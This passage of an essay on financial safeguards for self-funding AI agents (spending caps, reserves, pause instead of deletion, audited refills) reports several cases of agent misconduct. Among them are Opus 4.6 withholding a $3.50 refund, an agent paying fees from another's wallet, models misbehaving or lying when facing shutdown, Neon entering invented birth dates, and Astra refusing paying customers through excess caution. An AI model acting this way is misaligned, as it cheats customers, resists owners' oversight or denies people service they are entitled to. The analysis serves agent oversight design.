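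Churchill recommends a hard spending limit that the program checks before every paid action, and a limit on the rate of calls. When the agent reaches either limit, it stops and alerts a person. It should also stop when it meets an error it can't resolve. The evidence for this rule is stronger than for most of the others, since a working limit stops the spending regardless of the agent's reasoning. The agent can still do harm without spending much, so Churchill also recommends letting it propose corrections but not make them.

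A setting labelled "budget" may not be a limit of this kind. *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* (Tom's Hardware) describes how an attacker used a consultant's exposed access key to send over 60,000 requests overnight, despite a spending cap of $1,400. Alerts can also come too late. Amazon's cloud service logs an agent's action within minutes, but the cost reaches the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). The program that makes the payments therefore has to enforce the limit. It should estimate the cost of each call in advance, because an agent can overspend even a prepaid balance if its suppliers bill it afterwards.

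### Smoother income and limits on debt

An agent with lumpy income can be profitable and still run short. If its running costs are $11 a day and customers pay once a month, it needs $330 to cover the time between payments. If they pay weekly, it needs $77. Owners can ask customers to pay more often, or put large payments into a holding account that gives the agent a daily allowance.

The evidence for smoothing comes from people, such as the sugar-cane farmers with one payday a year. An Automaton with a monthly payday could drop into its "low_compute" tier at the end of every month. A daily wage would prevent this, and would also stop the agent from taking on commitments on payday that it can't afford. No published trial has compared agents paid monthly with agents paid daily.

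Smoothing known payments reduces the cash an agent needs to reach payday. It doesn't reduce the risk of losing customers, but having more customers does. Suppose all of an agent's $10 swing comes from one large customer. If four independent customers, each a quarter of the size, replaced it, their ups and downs would partly cancel out and the swing would fall to $5. The reserve needed for a 5% risk would then drop from $150 to about $37.

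A limit on borrowing guards against the debt trap. It should be well below the critical debt and count late bills and customers' advance payments as borrowing. Evidence from people is mixed on banning borrowing completely. Poor players in the borrowing games did better without credit, but access to a small loan was associated with less hardship in Chicago. A sensible compromise is to allow small loans for finishing promised work and none for new ventures, though researchers haven't yet tested this on agents.

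### Accounts with one purpose

A ring-fenced account holds money that the agent can spend only on one named purpose. Three such accounts would address kinds of corner-cutting that a general reserve does not.

Customers' money should stay in a separate account until the agent delivers the work. The agent then can't use a new customer's payment to finish an old customer's order, and it doesn't appear richer every time it takes an order. But it has to pay for the work from its own funds until delivery, so it needs more cash to start with.

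Opus 4.6 decided to keep $3.50 instead of refunding it because every dollar counted towards its final balance. A refund account would remove this incentive if it didn't count towards the agent's score and any leftover money went back to the owner. But the agent would then lose nothing by being too generous, so the owner should check a sample of refunds for abuse.

The third account can be spent only on checking work. A nearly bankrupt agent may otherwise skip a $1 check, because someone else would bear most of the cost of a fault. With a separate account, skipping the check doesn't free that dollar for anything else. Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries at companies whose cash flow had increased, which supports giving safety more money, but they didn't study separate accounts. None of the three accounts has been tested on agents.

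Too many ring-fenced accounts can leave an agent unable to pay a bill that it has enough money to cover. If $150 is split equally between five accounts, each holds $30, so the agent can't pay a $40 bill for a new server, even if it needs nothing from the other four accounts that month. Owners should therefore ring-fence only money that belongs to someone else and money for costs the agent might otherwise avoid.

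### Why survival tiers make things worse

The Automaton switches to a cheaper model when money runs low. This recreates the bandwidth tax, the loss of thinking capacity that scarcity causes, and can cost the agent more than it saves.

Suppose an agent does one $6 job a day and pays $2.50 a day for its server. A strong model costs $2 per job and succeeds 95% of the time. A cheap one costs 50 cents and succeeds 65% of the time. After a failure, the agent refunds the $6 and spends another $2 dealing with the complaint.

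| | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a successful day | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Result of a failed day | −$6.50 | −$5.00 |
| Average daily profit | $1.10 | $0.20 |
| Reserve that keeps the risk below 5% | $9 | $111 |

The last row uses the Lundberg bound, a stricter version of the ruin formula, because a single failure here is large compared with the reserve. With $50 left, the agent would have almost no chance of going broke using the strong model and about a one in four chance using the cheap one. The cheap model would still look like a saving on most days, since most of its jobs succeed.

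These success rates are invented, and a cheap model that succeeded 90% of the time would be the better choice at any balance. Owners should therefore choose a model based on the job rather than the balance. When money runs low, the agent is safer dropping new ventures and risky jobs first, and using the same model for work it owes. Nobody has published a trial comparing this policy with the Automaton's tiers at the same starting balance.

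### Asking for money early

An agent that can ask for help has an alternative to deceiving a customer or taking a reckless gamble. The OpenAI agent that paid fees from someone else's wallet had first failed to get free tokens. A simple way to request a few dollars might have prevented those payments, though the report doesn't show whether the agent would have used it.

The agent should ask for money early enough for its owner to look at its accounts and decide whether to continue. Two weeks' notice allows this, but an owner who hears an hour before the money runs out can only pay or refuse. The experience of banks suggests that the agent might not ask if asking counts against it, so the program could send the request automatically when the reserve falls to a set level.

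An agent could exaggerate its needs, so a refill request should include the agent's accounts and a list of what it owes. The owner must also be willing to refuse, because an agent that was sure of a refill would have less reason to economise. This rule is untested too.

### Stopping without deletion

An agent that loses its machine soon after its money runs out, as on build or die, may lie to get one more payment. Pausing the agent instead makes running out of money less final. The program stops the agent, saves its files, records and instructions, and restarts it if money arrives. Storing these usually costs far less than inference.

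In "Parisian" ruin, a related idea from insurance mathematics that Bai and Luo analyse, a business fails only if its balance stays below zero for longer than a set time. For an agent with an average profit of $1, a typical swing of $10 and a reserve of $150, a grace period of 30 days would cut the lifetime risk from 5% to about 1.3%, as would adding about $70 to the reserve. But the calculation assumes that the agent keeps working and earning while its balance is below zero, so somebody must be lending it money. A paused agent earns nothing, so it needs payment of an outstanding invoice or an owner willing to restart it.

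Experiments have shown that some models misbehave when they face shutdown, but those experiments haven't compared deletion with a pause. An easy test would give a model a dishonest way out of trouble, and tell it in half the runs that it will pause when its balance reaches zero and in the other half that the program will delete it. Pausing instead of deleting may make little difference to a model that treats any interruption as failure or wants only to finish its current task.

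Customers still need their money or their work while the agent is paused. A prepaid wind-down fund covers refunds, messages to customers, the transfer of records and the repair of anything left half finished. The fund adds no slack, because the agent can't spend it while trading. That restriction is needed so that the money is available at the end.

Without a wind-down fund, an insolvent business may stay open and take bigger risks. Many thrifts did this in the American savings and loan crisis, because their insurer couldn't afford to close all the insolvent ones. An agent's wind-down costs are easier to estimate than a thrift's, as long as the program updates the estimate whenever the agent accepts an order. Wind-down funds for agents are untested.

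### A sample budget

This example uses invented figures for an agent that writes and repairs small programs. In an average 30-day month, it earns $360 and spends $330: $210 on inference, $60 on servers and tools, $30 on checks, and $30 on refunds and repairs. Its average profit is therefore $1 a day, and its typical daily swing is $10.

| Account | Amount | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Operating account | $77 | One week of running costs |
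| Reserve | $150 | Losses, failed attempts and unexpected bills |
| Customers' money | $60 | Returned to customers, or released to the agent on delivery |
| Refunds and repairs | $30 | Putting right work already delivered |
| Checks | $30 | Testing work before delivery |
| Wind-down fund | $40 | Messages, storage, handover and half-finished repairs |

The accounts hold $387, of which $60 belongs to customers and $327 comes from the owner. If the agent needs its whole operating account for promised work, its slack is the $150 reserve. The agent would need about 150 days to save that reserve from its own profits and would be exposed to shocks in the meantime, so the owner pays for it at the start.

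Before each payment, the program checks that the day's spending will stay within a $25 cap. A faulty loop can therefore waste at most $25 before the agent stops and alerts the owner, who can lift the cap for a single large bill. The agent may owe lenders and suppliers no more than $50 in total, because its surplus is uncertain. The average surplus of $30 a month could in theory cover 15% monthly interest on a debt of up to $200.

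The remaining rules depend on the reserve. The middle column gives the chance of ever going broke at the top of each range, calculated with the ruin formula.

| Reserve | Risk at the top of the range | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above $230 | – | The owner takes everything over $230 |
| $150 to $230 | 1% | The owner takes half the profits |
| $75 to $150 | 5% | The agent keeps all profits and starts no new ventures |
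| $30 to $75 | 22% | The program sends the owner a request for money, with accounts |
| $0 to $30 | 55% | The agent takes no job on which it could lose more than $5 |
| $0 | – | The agent pauses and the wind-down fund pays for an orderly stop |

Each restriction also applies in the lower ranges, so an agent with $20 starts no new ventures either. It uses the same model for promised work in every range. The agent sees its slack and a list of what it owes as plain figures, without labels such as "critical".

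The percentages assume that the agent keeps its profits, so the payouts above $150 make the true long-run risk higher. The amounts for refunds, checks and winding down are guesses that the owner should replace with actual costs after a month or two. The owner will need much longer to establish the average profit. If it is zero, the agent has a 43% chance of using up its $150 within a year, and the owner has to decide how much longer to keep paying for the agent.

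## Whether slack weakens useful incentives

An owner who decides each month whether to keep paying for an unprofitable agent may find it hard to stop. An agent that can predict this has less reason to economise or to turn down bad projects. Economists know this problem well from state-owned factories and companies with more cash than they can use.

### Losses that the state covers

Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of a firm that expects someone else to cover its losses. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must close when it can't pay its bills. In the socialist economies of Eastern Europe, the state usually covered firms' losses, and managers knew that it would. Kornai argued that managers therefore paid little attention to profit, and that inefficient firms multiplied.

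In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) explain why managers might not believe a government that announces there will be no more rescues. In their model, a bank lends to a manager without knowing whether her project is good or poor. A good project finishes after one loan and makes a profit, while a poor one needs a second loan and never earns back the two combined. The manager has none of her own money at stake. She gains perks or a better reputation from finishing any project, but would regret starting one that the bank stopped halfway.

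Suppose each loan is $100 and a finished poor project brings the bank $150. If the bank refuses the second loan, it loses the $100 it has already lent. If it agrees, it lends $200 in total, gets back $150 and loses $50. So it agrees, and because a manager with a poor project expects this, she asks for the first loan. The bank would do better if it could commit in advance to refusing, because the manager would then never ask for the first loan. But once it has lent the first $100, it loses $50 more by refusing than by agreeing.

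An agent's owner can end up in the same position. Suppose an agent has spent $60 on a program that will sell for $50 and needs $30 more to finish it. The owner loses $60 by stopping but only $40 by paying for the rest. The agent can therefore get the money without deceiving anyone, as long as it spends enough before it asks.

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money between two banks, so that the first has nothing left to lend. The first bank can raise a poor project's value by supervising it closely. But it now has to share the proceeds with the second bank, which can't see how well the project was supervised, so the first bank makes less effort. If the expected proceeds fall from $150 to $90, a second loan of $100 no longer makes sense, and the threat to stop funding the project becomes believable. For an agent, a limit on total spending per project would come closer to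 this solution if the owner set it in advance and couldn't easily lift it. Handing the decision to a colleague would not be enough, because the colleague would also see that $30 buys a program worth $50.

A believable threat to stop projects can also discourage good ones. When Dewatripont and Maskin add slow but very profitable projects to their model, divided lending leads good managers to choose quick, modestly profitable ones instead. The threat has no effect if a manager gains even from a project that the bank stops halfway, because she will start it anyway. An agent that doesn't mind being stopped might do the same.

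### Cash with nothing useful to buy

Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that too much money can cause waste even when nobody promises a rescue. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has funded every project worth funding. Shareholders would like it back, but managers often prefer to keep it because running a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay.

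Jensen's main example was the oil industry of the 1970s and early 1980s. Oil companies wasted money by continuing to explore when there were too few good places to drill, and by buying businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen thought debt could prevent this, because managers can't spend money on expansion like this if they have to pay it out as interest.

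An agent with $5,000 and no good use for it might likewise start doubtful ventures, particularly if it has instructions to grow. But a reserve restricted to losses and unexpected bills leaves less room for such ventures than free cash flow, which a manager can spend on anything. An owner can also withdraw everything above a ceiling, which removes excess cash as Jensen proposed, but without using debt.

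Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati surveyed 264 departments of two multinational companies for *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996) and found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated more than those with very little or a great deal. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Nohria and Gulati argue that slack lets people experiment but also makes them less strict about ending experiments that fail.

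The survey recorded managers' opinions and did not change anyone's budget, so departments may have gained slack because they innovated successfully. An agent's owner can't use the results to work out how many dollars are too many, but the results make it less likely that the best amount of slack is zero or as much as possible.

### Slack that rises and falls with results

Slack need not weaken incentives if good results add to it and losses reduce it. This reply to the objections above comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to write agreements between people with different interests.

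*Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2006) analyzes a project whose income only the manager can see, so the manager could secretly take some of it. Investors can carry out the best contract by giving the project a credit line, and the unused credit is the manager's slack. The manager draws on the credit line in bad times, repays it in good ones, and receives dividends only once it is fully repaid. If the credit runs out, the investors end the project.

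Suppose the manager gets 60 cents of benefit from each dollar taken, because hiding money is wasteful. The contract then gives the manager 60% of the dividends. With a credit line of $100 and $40 drawn, the project has $60 of slack. Taking $10 gives the manager $6 but reduces the slack by $10, which delays the dividends and brings closure nearer. In the model, that costs the manager $6, so the manager gains nothing by taking the money. This is true whether the project has $60 of slack or $20.

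Limited liability makes large, rare losses harder to handle. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (2010), Bruno Biais, Thomas Mariotti and colleagues propose shrinking the business after losses, so that the manager always has enough at stake for the amount of business that remains.

The agent could run a $1 check for serious faults, but it has reason to do so only if a fault would cost it at least $25. Each job takes a day.

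1. The agent needs $25 of its reserve behind every open job. With $100, it may take four jobs a day.
2. After a fault, the owner takes $25 from the reserve to help pay for the repair. The agent has $75 left and may take only three jobs a day.
3. The agent adds $1 to the reserve for each job it finishes properly, and returns to four jobs when it reaches $100.

An agent under these rules always has a reason to run the check. It also can't make a last desperate bet like the one in the coin game, because an agent with less than $25 isn't allowed to take jobs.

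The drawback is that a careful agent can be penalized for bad luck. Even if it runs every check, 1% of its jobs go wrong, so it has a 63% chance of at least one fault in 100 jobs. The owner can be fairly sure that the agent did nothing wrong, because the rules gave it every reason to be careful, but must still cut its work. Otherwise, the next fault would carry no penalty. At three jobs a day, the agent needs nine days to earn back the $25, and the owner loses the profit on nine jobs in that time. Several faults in a row could force an honest agent to close.

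These contracts work only if the owner sticks to them even when they seem unfair. The owner would be tempted to restore the $25 out of sympathy, and doing so would often be profitable in the short run. The bank faces the same problem with the second loan.

An owner can still pay for the first reserve. In both models, a manager can start with something to lose, and the incentive comes from how results then change that amount. An automatic top-up after every loss removes the incentive, even if the reserve is small.

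### Paying workers early

The theory leaves open whether people with more cash in hand work less. Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* by changing when workers received their wages but not how much they earned. They hired 408 men in rural Odisha, India, when farm work was scarce. For two weeks the men stitched leaves into disposable plates for restaurants. On most days they earned 200 rupees plus 3 rupees per plate.

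One group, chosen at random, received almost all its pay on the last day. On the evening of day 8 or 9, the other group received what it had earned so far, and it received the rest on the last day. The early payment averaged more than 1,400 rupees, about as much as these men usually earned in a month at that time of year. Both groups still earned 3 rupees for every further plate.

Over the next three days, the men who received early pay repaid almost four times as much debt as the others and spent 40% more on their households. Their output rose by 6.9% relative to the other group. Among the poorer men it rose by 13%, while the better-off men showed no clear change.

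The men with cash worked faster and, if anything, more carefully. The researchers checked the plates for signs of inattention, such as extra leaves, extra stitches and pairs of holes where a worker had undone a stitch. These lapses fell by 0.08 standard deviations, a small change that could be chance (p = 0.09), and by 0.13 among the poorer men, where chance is a less likely explanation (p = 0.04). The share of plates that failed inspection was already about 1% and did not change significantly.

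In separate rounds with 150 of the same men, Kaur and colleagues varied the piece rate between 2 and 4 rupees and adjusted the daily wage to keep total pay about the same. Doubling the rate raised output by 0.04 standard deviations and did not reduce lapses. Early pay raised output by 0.11 standard deviations, so in this job relieving a shortage raised output more than a much stronger incentive did.

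That is good evidence against the idea that people work hard mainly because they are short of money. But the men were paid for every plate throughout, and the early payment was money they had already earned. The experiment shows that slack can coexist with a reward for output, but not what would have happened if the employer had promised to make up the wages of anyone who fell behind.

The reason for the improvement probably doesn't apply to software, because a language model has no money worries. The men learned on day 5 when their money would come, but their output changed only after it arrived and they could pay off a moneylender or buy household goods.

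### What a language model stands to lose

The managers in these theories and the men in Odisha wanted money for themselves. A language model's tendency to work comes largely from training, in which developers reward it for completing tasks. A low balance doesn't retrain the model while it is running an ordinary business.

Free computing evidently doesn't make every agent idle. Saul, the agent in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, had unlimited tokens, so it didn't have to earn its computing. It still made 1,129 tool calls in 24 hours, about one every 77 seconds, so something other than the threat of bankruptcy kept it busy. In the later 72-hour trial with seven models, which also didn't have to pay for their computing, Bottleneck Labs found that almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. The trials differed in length and in the businesses involved, so they are not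 a controlled comparison.

Having to pay its own way may prevent an agent from acting aimlessly, as *Build or Die* says, but the threat of bankruptcy could also encourage idleness. Suppose an agent has $60 and spends $5 a day when active and 10 cents a day when asleep. With no revenue, it will last 12 days if it works and 600 days if it sleeps. An agent that wants to avoid bankruptcy therefore has a reason to work only if it thinks the work will pay.

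Bankruptcy also stops businesses that lose money, which is useful whatever the agent wants. If an owner starts 20 agents and funds only those that can cover their costs, the survivors will on average have better businesses, even if no agent tried harder. An owner who covers every loss gives up this sorting. The sorting is imperfect, though, because an agent can also survive by cheating.

Developers could give money a stronger influence on a model by training it on the profits it makes. Training would then reinforce whatever raised those profits, which could include deception that nobody noticed.

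### Fifteen real businesses

In MMM-Bench, the most relevant recent trial, Andon Labs had three models run five real businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business received $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models had to come up with their own ideas and make as much profit as possible. They could not contact strangers to make sales, or sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot. They had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

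All 15 lost money.

| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models, so a self-funding agent would have lost more. Fable's best sellers were energy reports that builders need for permits, which brought in $316, and same-day printed funeral programmes, which brought in $338. The funeral business still lost more than any other.

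Adding revenue to losses gives an estimate of what each model spent. Fable spent about $342 per business and got back 41 cents of each dollar, while Neon spent about $282 and got back 9 cents. Every sale came through Google's advertising service. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with the roughly 4% that Faisal gives as typical for businesses run by people.

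Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor, even though an actor was available in time.

Neon needed less help than the other models, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. All three models started with the same amount of money, so the difference in honesty can't come from their budgets.

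### Why the winner sold nothing

The $1,000 may have given Astra enough slack to do very little. Astra had no rent or computing to pay for, and it finished with an average of $911 per business, so it was never close to bankruptcy. But slack can't be the whole reason Astra did so little, because Fable and Neon had the same slack and tried much harder to sell.

Fear of losing money is another possible reason. It fits the small advertising budget but not the refusal to serve customers who wanted to pay, because turning them away saved little and gave up revenue. That refusal looks more like fear of breaking a rule, as does Astra's reluctance to accept terms of service.

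Or Astra may have correctly predicted that it would lose money. Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The results support that calculation, since neither competitor got back half of what it spent. An agent that did nothing at all would have broken even and beaten all three models.

Results from a longer simulation also make pessimism reasonable. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which models run a simulated startup for 500 days. Most go broke, and a simple set of rules with no AI beats nearly all of them. But an earlier version of Astra made more money than the other models in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, so this family of models can trade actively when it predicts success.

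Astra's prediction was right, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, it owed more to pessimism than to data. The trial's short length also made the prediction more likely to come true. Advertising that loses money in the first 77 hours might pay for itself over a year, as customers return and the agent learns which advertisements work. A short trial that counts only profit penalises slow projects, much as the divided lenders do in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

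The most plausible explanation is that Astra made a reasonable guess about its chances from too little evidence, and was also unusually cautious about rules. Five businesses per model are too few to confirm this. An experimenter could give the same model $100 for some businesses and $1,000 for others, and charge rent in half of each group. If slack makes the model idle, it should sell more actively when it has less money. If the model is idle because it expects to lose money, a smaller balance should make little difference, but evidence that customers will pay should make it advertise more.

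### Three ways to refill a reserve

An owner who provides a reserve must decide what happens when it runs low. Suppose an agent does 60 jobs a month, starts each month with a reserve of $150, and could gain $3.50 by keeping a refund it owes.

With an unconditional refill, the owner restores the reserve to $150 each month, whatever happened. An agent that keeps the $3.50 ends the month with $3.50 more, so the owner adds $3.50 less. The agent gains nothing by cheating, unless the reserve would otherwise have run out before the refill. It gains nothing by honest work either. It also has more reason to gamble, like the player in the coin game who expects a rescue.

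Under a fixed allowance of, say, $50 a month, the agent keeps whatever it earns or saves. This restores its incentive to do honest work, but also its incentive to withhold the refund. The owner at least knows the cost in advance.

Making the refill conditional on profit addresses the effort problem most directly, but it can bring back the motive to deceive. A fixed threshold has the same flaw as an all-or-nothing target. If the owner adds $50 once the month's profit reaches $30, an agent heading for $27 gains $53.50 by keeping the $3.50 refund. A gradual rule is safer but doesn't remove the motive. If the owner adds a dollar for each dollar of profit, the agent still gains $7 by keeping the refund.

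This rule also gives money to the agents that need it least. It gives a refill to an agent that has hidden its faults but not to an honest one that has paid for several unlucky faults. None of the businesses in MMM-Bench would have qualified for a refill.

The third possibility is to refill the reserve only if an audit finds no misconduct. Suppose the owner examines five of the month's 60 jobs at random, contacts those customers, and refuses a $50 refill if the agent cheated any of them. The audit has a one in 12 chance of catching a single withheld refund, so withholding one costs the agent an average of $4.17, more than the $3.50 it gains.

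But refusing the refill isn't enough to deter large-scale cheating. An agent that withheld 60 refunds would gain $210 and could lose only the $50 refill, which is another form of limited liability. The owner therefore also needs to check every job once the sample turns up a problem, and repay the customers from the agent's balance. An agent that withheld ten refunds would then have a 39% chance of keeping $35 and a 61% chance of losing its refill, for an average loss of about $17.

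| Refill | Effort | Honesty | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Little reward for earning more | Little gain from small lies, more from gambling | Every loss, with no limit |
| Conditional on profit | Strongest reward, especially just below the target | Greater gain from hiding losses | Low, but unlucky honest agents may close |
| Conditional on audited conduct | No reward for earning more | Cheating costs more, if audits can find it | Audits, plus the losses of honest agents |

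Of these rules, the audit best encourages honesty, provided that the auditor relies on customers and bank records rather than the agent's own reports. It doesn't encourage effort, because an agent that does no work all month cheats nobody and passes every audit. Under this rule, Astra might have qualified for a refill in all five of its businesses.

The owner could therefore combine audited refills with a share of the profits for the agent's reserve and a limit on total refills. With a limit of three $50 refills, an agent that never makes a profit can cost its owner at most $150, plus $5 a month for five checks at $1 each. Sharing profits still gives the agent some reason to hide losses, so the share should be small enough for the audits to deter it from doing so. No published trial has compared these rules on AI agents.

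The owner should set the limit before the agent starts, when there is no half-finished project to save. Some honest agents with slow but promising businesses will reach the limit and close. Raising it for them would save some good businesses, but other agents would then have reason to expect the same treatment.
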